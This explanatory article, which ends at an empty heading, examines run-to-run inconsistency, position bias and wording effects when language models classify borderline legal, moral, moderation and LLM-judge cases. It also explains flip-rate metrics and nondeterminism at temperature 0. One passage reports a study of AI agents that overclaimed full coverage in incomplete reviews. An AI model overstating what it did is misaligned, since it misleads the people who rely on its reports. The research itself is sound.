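# Run-to-run inconsistency and position bias when language models classify borderline cases

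## What is a borderline case, and how is inconsistency about it measured?

A large language model is a program that takes in a text, computes how likely each possible continuation is, and writes one out. People increasingly use these models to classify, for example to decide whether a refund request meets a shop's policy, whether a forum comment is acceptable, which party should win a lawsuit, or which of two chatbot answers is better. Many of these categories have no sharp boundary, and the model's verdict (the category or preference it finally outputs) can be inconsistent for cases near the boundary. Run-to-run inconsistency means the verdict changes when someone sends the identical question again. Position bias is a systematic preference for an option because of its position in the prompt, such as being listed first. A verdict can also change because of other cases the model has just seen.

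### Vague categories

A category is vague if it lacks a sharp boundary. Its borderline cases are those that competent speakers can be unsure about even when they know all the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives stock examples such as "heap", "tall" and "old". One grain of wheat is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn a non-heap into a heap, yet a million grains are a heap. Many words used in law, morality and company policy are also vague.

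*United States v. Deleon* (Rosenbaum, 2024) is an example from law. A federal appeals court had to decide whether a robber had "physically restrained" a cashier, which would lengthen his sentence. Deleon pointed a gun across a shop counter, took the money, and left after about a minute. Nothing in the record shows that he touched anyone. Writing for the court, Rosenbaum ruled that this was physical restraint, because earlier decisions bound the court to ask whether the robber had left his victim "no alternative but compliance". In a separate concurrence, she wrote that without those decisions she would have ruled the other way, since a purely psychological restraint is not a physical one. She thinks the text is clear, so she might well reject the word "vague". But an earlier panel of the same court had considered almost the same facts as a hypothetical and said they would make a closer case.

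The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives a moral example, the question of when a fertilized egg develops into a person. It also describes a detective who concedes that a killing is borderline murder and then can no longer simply believe that it is murder.

The policy example comes from *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026). A customer asks the games shop Steam to refund a game bought nine days ago and played for three hours, after an update removed the online co-op mode that the shop page had advertised. The paraphrased policy guarantees a refund if the customer asks within 14 days of purchase and has played for less than two hours. Any other request goes to review, with no guaranteed outcome. The model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the co-op request in one of six tries.

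More facts would not obviously help in any of these cases. This separates a borderline case in the strict sense from one where somebody merely lacks information. A boy may look borderline obese until his mother calculates his body mass index. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such a case "relative" because a better method of inquiry can settle it, and calls a case "absolute" if no inquiry could settle it. An experiment can easily blur this distinction, because a short fact sheet may leave out something that matters. When Yao and colleagues asked three people to judge 40 of their requests, they guarded against this by allowing "insufficient information" as an answer. Only one request ended up with that label.

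Ambiguity is different from vagueness. "Child" is ambiguous because it can mean somebody's offspring or a young person, and a speaker can clear this up by saying which meaning they intend. But "child" in the sense of "young person" is still vague, because some teenagers are neither clearly children nor clearly not. *Vagueness* (Égré, 2026), however, treats vagueness as a special form of ambiguity, in which the competing meanings are very close together ("taller than 185 cm", "taller than 186 cm") rather than far apart, like the two meanings of "bat". On either view, a better definition in a prompt settles whether "physically restrained" means bodily restraint or forced compliance, but leaves unclear how much blocking of a doorway counts.

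Égré pictures vagueness by reading "tall" as "taller than t", where nothing fixes t exactly. If t varies around 180 cm, the chance that a man counts as tall rises smoothly with his height, along an S-shaped curve, instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at a single point. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a hidden sharp boundary, but the curve is the same either way. A category like "at fault" is more complicated because people must also decide which features matter and how much weight to give each one.

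### From a probability to a verdict

At each step, a language model assigns a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. If the model must answer with a single word, the probability p of a "yes" verdict is the probability of that token. If it reasons in writing first, p is the total probability of all the lines of reasoning that end in "yes". Researchers can't read that total off directly, so they estimate it by resampling, which means sending the identical prompt many times and counting how often the verdict is "yes".

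Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. The software divides the model's score for each token by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities, so a low temperature exaggerates the differences between tokens. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 70% at temperature 1 and "no" has 30%. At temperature 0.5 the probability of "yes" rises to about 84%, and at temperature 2 it falls to about 60%. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token.

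Commercial models do not always return the same text at temperature 0, although in principle they should. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, saw verdicts change at temperature 0, and so did Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, even with the model version held fixed. Both papers suggest the same possible causes, but neither establishes them. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and a provider may send the same prompt to different machines or process it alongside other users' requests. A tiny difference could change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks early in a long argument, and so change the text that follows.

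### Four ways to score the same twenty answers

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme define stability as the share of runs that return the most common verdict. If 14 of 20 runs return a verdict for party 2 and the other six for party 1, the model's stability on that question is 70%. With two possible verdicts, stability cannot fall below 50%. They call a model "unstable" on a question if even one of the 20 runs returns a different verdict from the rest.

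Authors use "flip rate" for different quantities. If 14 of 20 runs give one label and 6 give the other, the flip rate in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) is 30%, the share of runs outside the majority. Ayyagari's flip rate is 44%, the share of pairs of runs that disagree (14 × 6 = 84 of 190 pairs).

The second definition is the probability that two runs give different verdicts, which is probably what a user wants to know. If each run independently gives "yes" with probability p, both give "yes" with probability p² and both give "no" with probability (1 − p)², so they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). At p = 0.7 that is 42%. The count of pairs gives 44% because it never pairs a run with itself, but the two figures converge over many runs. Disagreement peaks at 50% when p = 0.5 and falls to 18% at p = 0.9.

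Mixing up the definitions can lead to misread results. Yagubyan interprets an average flip rate of about 14% as one evaluation in seven changing on a re-run. This is right when a single run is compared with the majority verdict, but two single runs disagree more often, 24% of the time on a question where 14% of runs fall outside the majority. One of Yagubyan's questions has a flip rate of 56%, although two possible verdicts would cap the rate at 50%. The model could also declare a tie, and with three possible verdicts the most common one can account for as little as a third of runs.

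Entropy, the fourth measure, measures how evenly the verdicts are split. For two verdicts it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which ranges from 0 bits when every run agrees to 1 bit at an even split. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) has a model judge each case alone ten times and uses the entropy of its verdicts as the measure of baseline uncertainty.

| Measure | 14 against 6 | 19 against 1 |
|---|---|---|
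| Stability (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme) | 70% | 95% |
| Flip rate, runs outside the majority (Yagubyan) | 30% | 5% |
| Flip rate, pairs that disagree (Ayyagari) | 44% | 10% |
| Entropy (Temkit) | 0.88 bits | 0.29 bits |
| "Unstable" if any run differs | yes | yes |

The bottom row is the most sensitive to the number of runs. For a case with p = 0.95, the answers will differ at least once in 19% of sets of four runs, 40% of sets of ten, and 64% of sets of twenty, even though the model has not changed. Ayyagari makes the same point and warns against comparing the share of wavering cases between studies with different numbers of runs.

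Even within one study, how consistent a model appears depends on the measure. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) had a model judge each of 774 incomplete reviews eight times, deciding whether the AI agent that wrote the review had admitted the gap, failed to mention it, or claimed full coverage. All eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the reviews, while a single verdict matched the most common one for its review 97.7% of the time. Of the 69 reviews with split verdicts, 43 were split between failing to mention the gap and claiming full coverage, where one would expect the boundary to be vague.

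### Chance variation and systematic shifts

Resampling measures random variation, so it cannot detect a bias that acts the same way every time. A model that always picks the first answer returns the same verdict on every run and gets a perfect stability score. To find such a bias, an experimenter has to change something that should not matter and check whether p changes. Two common changes are swapping the order of the options, or of the answers being compared, and adding earlier cases to the prompt.

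A flip rate can mix run-to-run randomness with position bias. Yagubyan studied LLM judges, which are language models that score or compare the outputs of other models, and shuffled the order of the two answers between trials. If a judge always picked the first answer, its verdicts, tallied by answer, would split about evenly, and its flip rate would be near 50% even with no randomness in the judge. Yagubyan's flip rates may therefore include some position bias. Ayyagari's main experiment kept the order fixed, so position could not affect the flip rate, but the experiment also could not detect a constant preference for one position.

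A small formula helps to keep chance and bias apart. The log-odds of "yes" is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). It is zero when both verdicts are equally likely and grows as "yes" becomes likelier. Suppose that

log-odds of "yes" = evidence + bias

where evidence is how strongly the facts of the case favour "yes", and bias is whatever the order or the context adds. If the evidence is 0, a bias of +0.5 puts p at about 62% and a bias of −0.5 puts it at about 38%. The majority verdict changes. If the evidence is 3, the same two biases give about 97% and 92%, and hardly anyone would notice.

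A small bias changes p by roughly p(1 − p) times the bias, and p(1 − p) is exactly half the disagreement rate given earlier. So the cases that flip most often by chance are also the ones where a given small bias changes p the most. Because this follows from the shape of the curve alone, a study that finds larger order effects on borderline cases has not shown that models handle those cases in a special way.

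The formula is an illustration, not a finding about how models work internally. It assumes that the bias is equally strong for every case, which may well be false. It also counts any shift as "bias", though some shifts may be reasonable. For example, the Steam customer's three hours of play stand out next to three past refunds for games played under two hours. Yao and colleagues allow that noticing this contrast can be a sensible way to read precedents. Whether variation between runs is an error is a separate question.

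Statisticians do use the same form to describe the verdicts of LLM judges, though not how the judges reach them. They usually start with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and derives the chance of a win from the difference in strengths. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds a term for position to that difference. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) adds a constant preference for the answer shown first, and also explains why position bias is comparatively easy to measure. An experimenter can show the same two answers in both orders, which changes their position but not their quality. A judge's preference for long answers is harder to isolate, because swapping the order doesn't change an answer's length.

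Omitting the position term can make a judge seem much less sensitive to quality than it is. *OSCAR* (2026) demonstrates this with a judge whose estimated sensitivity fell from 1 to 0.08 as its position effect grew from 0 to 4, although its true sensitivity did not change. A judge that nearly always picks the first answer contradicts itself when the order changes, and a model without a position term can account for this only as low sensitivity to quality.

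### Choosing the cases

The results of all these measures depend on which cases are tested, and researchers choose borderline cases in three ways. Some use human disagreement, as Blair-Stanek and Van Durme did in taking 500 federal appeals in which one of the judges had dissented. Some use their own judgement, as Temkit did in writing seven "ambiguous" items for each of three subjects. Others choose cases on which the model's own verdicts were split, which makes it partly circular to then conclude that the model is inconsistent on borderline cases.

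Yao and colleagues selected their cases this way, keeping the 65 of 310 candidate requests that DeepSeek approved in one, two or three of four tries. A request with p = 0.5 passes that filter 88% of the time, but one with p = 0.95 still passes 19% of the time. They later re-ran the 65 together with 72 requests from outside the selection, and in four new tries DeepSeek gave mixed answers on only 42 of the 137. At most 42 of the 65 requests selected as borderline therefore got mixed answers, and at least 23 got the same answer all four times.

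Yao and colleagues based their main results on fresh runs made after selection, so the runs used to choose the cases didn't count toward the measured inconsistency. This doesn't make the selected cases typical. Different models also don't necessarily waver on the same cases. On 34 requests under invented policies, also chosen because DeepSeek split on them, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 each gave the same verdict twice on 32, though Yao and colleagues acknowledge that two runs are a weak test.

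Choosing borderline cases by human judgement avoids this circularity but doesn't capture the model's own uncertainty. Temkit found that models gave the same verdict in all ten runs 79% of the time on items labelled ambiguous. Human judgements also varied. Five outside raters sorted Temkit's 63 items into clearly positive, ambiguous and clearly negative, and all five agreed on only 41% of them.

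## How often does a model change its verdict when the same question is repeated?

How often a model changes its verdict on a legal question varies widely between models. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked three leading models of 2024 the same 500 legal questions, 20 times each, at temperature 0. Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its verdict at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 50.4%. Other researchers have run similar experiments on moral dilemmas, harmful requests, hateful tweets and LLM judges, but comparing their headline figures directly would be misleading, partly because the number of runs alone can change such a figure several-fold.

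### Legal verdicts

When choosing split federal appeals, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme left out very long decisions, very short ones (which tend to depend on simple procedural points), and lawsuits under state law, which differs from state to state. They then had OpenAI's o1 model condense each decision into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. They told o1 to argue both sides equally strongly and not to hint at who had won. o1 also changed the names, because the tested models had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. The researchers had the tested model reason step by step, then asked it in a second call which party should prevail.

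A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite verdicts on the same question, and found no unsound analysis. The answers weighed the arguments or interests differently. For example, one question split all three models, and the verdict depended on whether the answer found that a restriction on commercial speech went further than the state's interest required. Sound analyses for opposite verdicts are what one would expect of a vague category. But each prompt already contained the best arguments for both sides, so a model could produce a respectable analysis for either verdict by adopting that side's arguments.

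The three models mostly changed their verdicts on different questions. All three were inconsistent on only 24 questions, though that is about twice the 11.5 expected by chance if their instabilities were unrelated. The correlations between their stability scores ranged from 0.12 to 0.18. A judge's dissent shows that a case is hard for people, but it is a poor predictor of whether a particular model will change its verdict.

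Claude 3.5 Sonnet was by far the most stable of the three models, but it agreed with the court only 52.9% of the time, compared with 53.9% for GPT-4o and 46.4% for Gemini. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme describe Claude and GPT-4o as slightly but significantly better than chance. They get a margin of error of about one percentage point by treating 10,000 calls as independent, but those calls cover only 500 questions. With 500 independent answers, the margin would be about four points, and none of the three models would clearly differ from a coin toss. The models agreed with one another much more often than with the court, 70% to 79% of the time. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest, as one possible explanation, that the summaries tilt each question towards one side. If so, the models faced easier questions than the judges did.

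All three models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a rerun on 2026 models. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested o1 on 50 of the questions. It was unstable on 14 (28%, ± 12 points), a lower rate than GPT-4o's 43%, even though o1's temperature was fixed at 1.

Evidence on newer models comes from other kinds of question. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 answered eight questions about each of two cancer research papers 30 times. For the first paper, it gave the same answer every time to six of the questions, and all 18 deviating answers, out of 240, came from the other two. On several questions where its answers varied, GPT-5 alternated between the experts' consensus and the answer of the one expert who disagreed. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on questions about eligibility rules with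 nested exceptions, which have definite answers. On the scenario that models failed most often, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the same wrong answer in all three runs.

### Moral verdicts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had four models judge 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The models chose among five verdicts: the narrator is at fault, the other party is, everyone is, no one is, or there is too little information. Each model judged each post three times at temperature 0.4. The verdict varied across the three runs on 3.9% of posts for GPT-4.1, 6.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 9.8% for Qwen2.5 72B and 13.4% for DeepSeek V3. The posts were not selected for difficulty, and more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party.

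Van Nuenen and Sachdeva then had another model edit the posts. After small surface edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, a single verdict on the edited post differed from the most common of the three original verdicts 7.5% of the time. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the effect of surface edits falls largely within the "noise floor" of 4% to 13% self-disagreement.

That comparison uses two different measures. The noise floor counts a post if any of three runs differs from the others, whereas the flip rate compares one new run with a majority verdict. If there are two possible verdicts and "yes" has probability p, three runs split with probability 3p(1 − p). A fourth run differs from the majority of the first three with probability p(1 − p)(1 + 4p(1 − p)), which is between one third and two thirds as large. The average noise floor was 8.3%, so rerunning the unedited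 posts would have flipped only about 3% to 5.5% of verdicts. This calculation is rough because the models had five verdicts to choose from, but it suggests that trivial edits did change some verdicts. For GPT-4.1, the rate of surface flips (7.3%) is higher than even the uncorrected noise floor.

Rewriting the narration had a much larger effect, flipping 24.3% of verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute this to point of view, and third-person versions flipped the most verdicts (27.3%). But new first-person versions flipped 21.3%, although the original posts were already in the first person. These versions replaced the forum's language with that of an ordinary ethical dilemma and ended with the question "Am I at fault?" Much of the effect may therefore come from losing the forum's vocabulary and conventions.

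The format of the request also affected verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested this on 1,200 texts, of which 100 were unedited posts. On those 100, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the same instructions into the system message, where developers put standing instructions for a model, changed 22.5%. Across the full sample, the structured formats agreed with each other 67.6% of the time. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model when the request stayed the same, but 39% of its verdicts changed when the instructions moved to the system message.

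Dropping the instructions and letting the models reply freely changed 55% of verdicts. This figure is less reliable because another model had to assign each free reply to one of the five verdicts. Two people who did the same for a sample of replies agreed only 66.1% of the time.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the format matters more than anything else they varied. Their sample probably exaggerates the difference because it contained equal numbers of posts for four of the verdicts. In the full collection, most verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. Verdicts that no one was at fault flipped most often, though the paper gives their flip rate as 30.2% in one place and 54.0% in another. In one post, a man asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's request for caffeinated tea, since caffeine makes her anxious. Three of the four models found no one at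 fault, but three blamed him when his closing question became "I don't think I did anything wrong here".

Models that reason at length before answering were not clearly more consistent. Four of them, including DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, had an overall flip rate of 19.4% on the 1,200 texts. The three that show their reasoning were less consistent on posts where they rechecked their conclusions. Their verdicts agreed across formats 37.9% of the time on posts where the reasoning included such checks in every format, and 76.2% of the time on posts where it never did. The models tended to recheck on the same posts, so hard posts probably cause both the rechecking and the changed verdicts.

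The study also found that edits to a post flipped a model's verdict more often when its verdicts on the unedited post varied more between runs. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had each model judge 200 unedited posts 15 times. They used 14 of the runs to measure entropy, scaled so that 1 means an even split over all five verdicts, and compared the remaining run with the verdicts on edited posts to count flips. The results section gives correlations between entropy and flip rate from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, but the abstract gives 0.37 to 0.71. Their statistical model predicts flips on 15% to 25% of edits at an entropy of 0.05 and on 35% to 55% at 0.4.

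Part of this link would appear even without edits, because verdicts on uncertain posts also vary between runs. A scaled entropy of 0.4 corresponds to a split of about 65 to 35 between two verdicts, and at that split two runs on the same unedited post disagree about 45% of the time. Repeating the question on the most uncertain posts would therefore produce about as many changes as the edits did. At an entropy of 0.05, two runs disagree only about 3% of the time, so the edits account for most of the changes on those posts.

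### Refusals and content moderation

A chatbot has to treat a dubious request as harmful or acceptable, and its developer's policy rarely draws a sharp line. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on 876 requests from two collections of harmful prompts. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of requests had responses with different labels.

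Those figures mix random variation with the effect of changing the temperature. With the temperature fixed at 0, between 4.9% and 12.0% of requests got different labels across the five seeds. At temperature 1, the range was 12.6% to 23.6%.

Some of the flips came from the judge. Larsen found that Qwen 2.5 gave the same text five times at temperature 0 for 154 requests, but the judge still gave mixed labels on nine of them. For Llama 3.1, this happened on only one of 643 such requests. The three-way labelling also inflates the figures, because many changes were between refusal and partial help. Counting partial help as refusal cut the average flip rate over all 20 runs from 24.9% to 11.4%.

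Flips were most common where people can disagree about what counts as harm. For Llama 3.1, requests to reproduce copyrighted text had a mean stability of only 57%, compared with 99% for requests about self-harm, though there were only 15 self-harm requests. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword, so these categories are rough. He also reports that requests the models complied with more often were less stable, and takes this to mean that models waver on borderline requests. But these models refused about 80% or more of the time, so a request they sometimes complied with would nearly always have a lower stability score, whatever the reason.

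In content moderation, repeated runs agree closely. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech, three times at temperature 1 under each of 12 task designs. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if runs agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. The median kappa was 0.91. If a model labels 30% of tweets as hate speech, a kappa of 0.91 means that two runs disagree on about 4% of tweets. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, was less consistent, with kappas from 0.19 to 0.80.

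Changing the task design lowered the median agreement to 0.76, which means about 10% of tweets received a different label, on the same assumption. The designs differed in minor ways, such as whether the model saw tweets singly or in groups of six, and whether it also had to state its confidence. Grouping the tweets lowered the share that models labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points on average. As with GPT-4.1 on the Reddit posts, repeating a single set-up would not have revealed this effect.

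An overall score can hide changes in individual verdicts. *BELLS-O* (2026) ran content-moderation systems five times and calls the variation between runs negligible because the standard deviation of accuracy never exceeded 0.74 percentage points. But accuracy stays the same if ten verdicts change from right to wrong and ten others change from wrong to right.

### LLM judges

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found much lower agreement when models judge the quality of text. They ran three open models three times each with random sampling. In one task, the model decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its source article. In another, it compared two chatbot conversations and chose the better one or declared a tie.

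Haldar and Hockenmaier measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, and they treat an alpha of 0.8 as good agreement. The correction matters when one verdict is much more common than the other. For example, two judges who ignore the case and each pick the same label at random 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of cases.

| Judge | Summaries (alpha) | Chatbot conversations (alpha) |
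|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Qwen 3, the most consistent of the three models, gave the same judgment in all three runs on only 61.3% of the chatbot comparisons. Choosing the better of two decent answers is often a borderline decision, and here the judge could also call a tie. Haldar and Hockenmaier ask whether the models are at fault or the tasks are poorly defined.

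They also report that switching off sampling hurts performance. On the summaries, agreement with human labels fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points compared with an average single run. This is weak evidence that performance got worse, because for all three models the fall was no larger than the standard deviation between runs.

Other judges have been much more consistent. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), 12 models judged the same material five times at temperature 0, and agreement never fell below 95.5%. Correcting for chance made little difference. The temperature was lower than in Haldar and Hockenmaier's experiment, but the tasks and models also differed, so the two results don't show how much of the gap is due to temperature.

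### Why the number of runs matters

Several of these studies report the share of cases on which at least one run gave a different verdict, which rises with the number of runs. If there are two possible verdicts and a model gives one of them with probability p on each independent run, the probability that n runs include both verdicts is 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.95, that is about 14% for three runs, 23% for five and 64% for 20.

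| Study | Cases | Runs | Temperature | Cases with a split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blair-Stanek and Van Durme | Split appeals | 20 | 0 | 10.6% to 50.4% |
| Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Reddit dilemmas | 3 | 0.4 | 3.9% to 13.4% |
| Larsen | Harmful requests | 5 | 0 | 4.9% to 12.0% |
| Larsen | Harmful requests | 5 | 1 | 12.6% to 23.6% |
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Chatbot comparisons, Qwen 3 only | 3 | Sampling on | 38.7% |

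The legal figures would have been lower if the test had used only three runs. For GPT-4o and Gemini, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme found disproportionately many questions with a stability just under 100%. If one of a question's 20 runs gives a different answer, three runs chosen at random include it only 15% of the time, so the question would usually look stable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unstable questions did not cluster near 100% stability, so its figure would probably have dropped less.

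Measuring the share of pairs of runs that disagree avoids this problem, because extra runs make the estimate more precise without pushing it up. When three runs split two to one, two of the three pairs disagree. The Reddit figures therefore correspond to roughly 2.6% to 8.9% of pairs, and Qwen 3's figure to at least 26%. Converting the appeals figures in the same way would require the exact split on each question. Krippendorff's alpha is also calculated from pairs of ratings, which explains why Haldar and Hockenmaier saw no significant change in it with up to ten runs. Even on a common scale, the studies would differ in temperature and in how hard their cases were.

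### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers

Any variation at temperature 0 has to come from the calculation of the probabilities, where rounding makes a sum depend on the order of the additions. If a computer keeps only three digits, 1230 + 23.4 comes out as 1250 instead of 1253.4. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example in which a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰. The result is 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, but it would be 0.1 if the computer subtracted 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then added 0.1.

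A graphics chip that repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times returns exactly the same numbers each time, so rounding alone does not make a calculation random. According to Thinking Machines Lab, the operations that produce a language model's text don't depend on which of the chip's cores finishes first. The lab therefore rejects the common explanation that results vary because parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of the additions.

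A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch varies with how busy the server is. If the batch is large, each core can add up all the numbers for one request. If it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split one long sum between several cores and combine the partial sums at the end. The same numbers are then added in a different order, which changes the rounding. The user sees the same prompt produce different results and can't tell what else was in the batch.

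These differences change the chosen token only when the top two candidates have almost the same score (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), thousands of responses from OpenAI's models with fixed seeds rarely diverged, and then mostly at a few positions in the text.

A model's verdict usually stays the same even when the wording of its response changes. In Larsen's experiment at temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to 17.6% of requests, and its verdict changed on 9.2%. Llama 3.1 gave identical responses to 73.4% of requests, and its verdict changed on 5.1%.

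Research summarised in *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that, besides batch size, the number and type of graphics chips and the precision of the stored numbers change models' answers at temperature 0. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* lists two more causes. One is the reuse of stored calculations from earlier requests. The other arises in models that send each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, where a tiny numerical difference can change which sub-network handles a token. Companies that host the same open model may also compress it differently or wrap the prompt in a different template.

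Engineers can remove the effect of batch size by making the software add numbers in the same order no matter how many requests it is handling. Thinking Machines Lab released software that does this, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted it. This method is slower. A discussion of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* on OpenAI's developer forum mentions a test in which a task took 42 seconds instead of 26.

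A vague instruction doesn't always produce variation, even without such measures. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) told Claude Haiku 4.5 that architects should spend "slightly" more time on innovation, and the model had to turn this into a percentage. At temperature 0 it chose 50% in all 30 runs, and it also chose 50% every time for "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly". The model apparently favored 50% strongly enough that rounding in its calculations could not change the choice, though people might well disagree about what these words mean.

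Users of some recent models can't set the temperature to 0. According to *Transcribe, Then Reason* (2026), Anthropic has deprecated the setting for Claude Opus 4.7. Results can also change over time under the same model name. *Confidently Wrong* reports that Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on one set of rules rose from 89.7% in March to 98.5% in April. An update to the model or a change in the prompts could explain the rise. Differences between runs spread over several weeks may therefore reflect a changed model as well as chance.

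## Does the order or wording of the answer options change legal and moral verdicts?

Models often change their verdict when a question keeps its meaning but changes its form. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, asked 15 models about 138 insurance claims, wording each question in nine ways. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of claim and model, the nine verdicts did not all agree. However, a model that ignores the claim and answers "no" every time also counts as changing its verdict.

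### One insurance claim, nine questions

American judges often ask how an ordinary speaker would understand a legal text. Judge Kevin Newsom consulted language models about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, and later about "physically restrained" in *Deleon*. He reasoned that models can predict how people use words because they train on so much everyday text.

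To test this idea, Purushothama and colleagues took insurance claims from an earlier experiment on people. Each gives a definition from the policy and describes a loss that may or may not fall under it. For example, Steve's policy covers car accessories, and an accident damages his GPS. The disputed terms, which include "accessory", "accidental" and "wear and tear", are mostly vague categories. The researchers tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and 14 open models with up to 70 billion parameters, all at temperature 0. They read each verdict from the probabilities of the first token, so the models could not reason before answering.

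The paper illustrates the nine questions with a claim based on *Snell*. John has insurance for his "landscaping" work. He installs an in-ground trampoline in a family's backyard, their daughter is injured on it, and the family successfully sues him. Each question first asks the model to consider how ordinary speakers would understand "landscaping". The last column below gives the calculated verdict of a hypothetical model that always answers "no", or "A" if the options have letters.

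| Question | Answer that means "covered" | Verdict of the imaginary model |
|---|---|---|
| Is John covered, yes or no? | Yes | Not covered |
| Is John covered, no or yes? | Yes | Not covered |
| Is John not covered, yes or no? | No | Covered |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | Yes | Not covered |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | No | Covered |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | No | Covered |
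| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | Yes | Not covered |
| A. John is covered. B. John is not covered. | A | Covered |
| A. John is not covered. B. John is covered. | B | Not covered |

The imaginary model's verdicts split five to four on every claim, whatever the facts. A model that always answers "yes" or "A" also splits five to four, but with the majority reversed. The smallest instruction-tuned Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, behaved almost like this second model. It found all 138 customers covered when asked the plain yes-or-no question, and its verdicts split five to four on 129 of the claims.

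GPT-4 was much more consistent. All nine of its verdicts agreed on only five claims, but at least seven agreed on 125. The next table shows the share of each model's verdicts that differed from its own majority verdict on the same claim, calculated from the paper's tallies. With nine questions per claim, this share cannot exceed 44%. The last column shows the share of the variation in people's answers that the model's probabilities explain, using whichever question gave the best fit.

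| Model | Claims "covered" on the plain question | Verdicts outside the majority | Best fit with people (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77 of 138 | 18% | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59 of 138 | 29% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 138 | 23% | 0.20 |
| Gemma 7B | 131 of 138 | 25% | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 138 of 138 | 44% | 0.01 |

Consistency across the questions doesn't show that a model is responding to the facts. Llama 8B was more consistent than Llama 70B, yet it rejected every claim on the plain question, including the 84 that most people accepted.

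Some questions produced the minority verdict far more often than others. "Do you disagree that John is covered?" did so in 61% of the combinations of claim and model, compared with 9% for the plain question. Replacing "yes or no" with "no or yes" raised the 9% to 13%. Purushothama and colleagues also repeated the analysis without the four questions that produced the minority verdict most often. On the remaining five, GPT-4 gave the same verdict every time for 92 of the 138 claims. Across all the models, the verdict stayed the same in about a third of combinations. Dropping the worst questions after seeing the results is bound to improve these figures, but they are still well above the 6% expected if each verdict were a coin toss.

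Much of the inconsistency therefore comes from negation. In a severe case, the instruction-tuned Llama 70B's share of "covered" verdicts was 46 percentage points higher for "Do you agree that John is covered?" than for "Do you agree that John is not covered?", and nearly all its verdicts on the second question were "not covered". So on at least 46% of the claims, it agreed both that the customer was covered and that the customer was not.

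Purushothama and colleagues point out that people find double negatives hard too, and the people in the earlier experiment saw only one version of the question. The study therefore can't show that models are less consistent than people across the nine wordings. It also can't show that vagueness causes the inconsistency, because the analysis pools claims that divided people with claims on which they agreed, and a model that misreads "not" will do so on clear cases too.

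### Agreement with ordinary speakers

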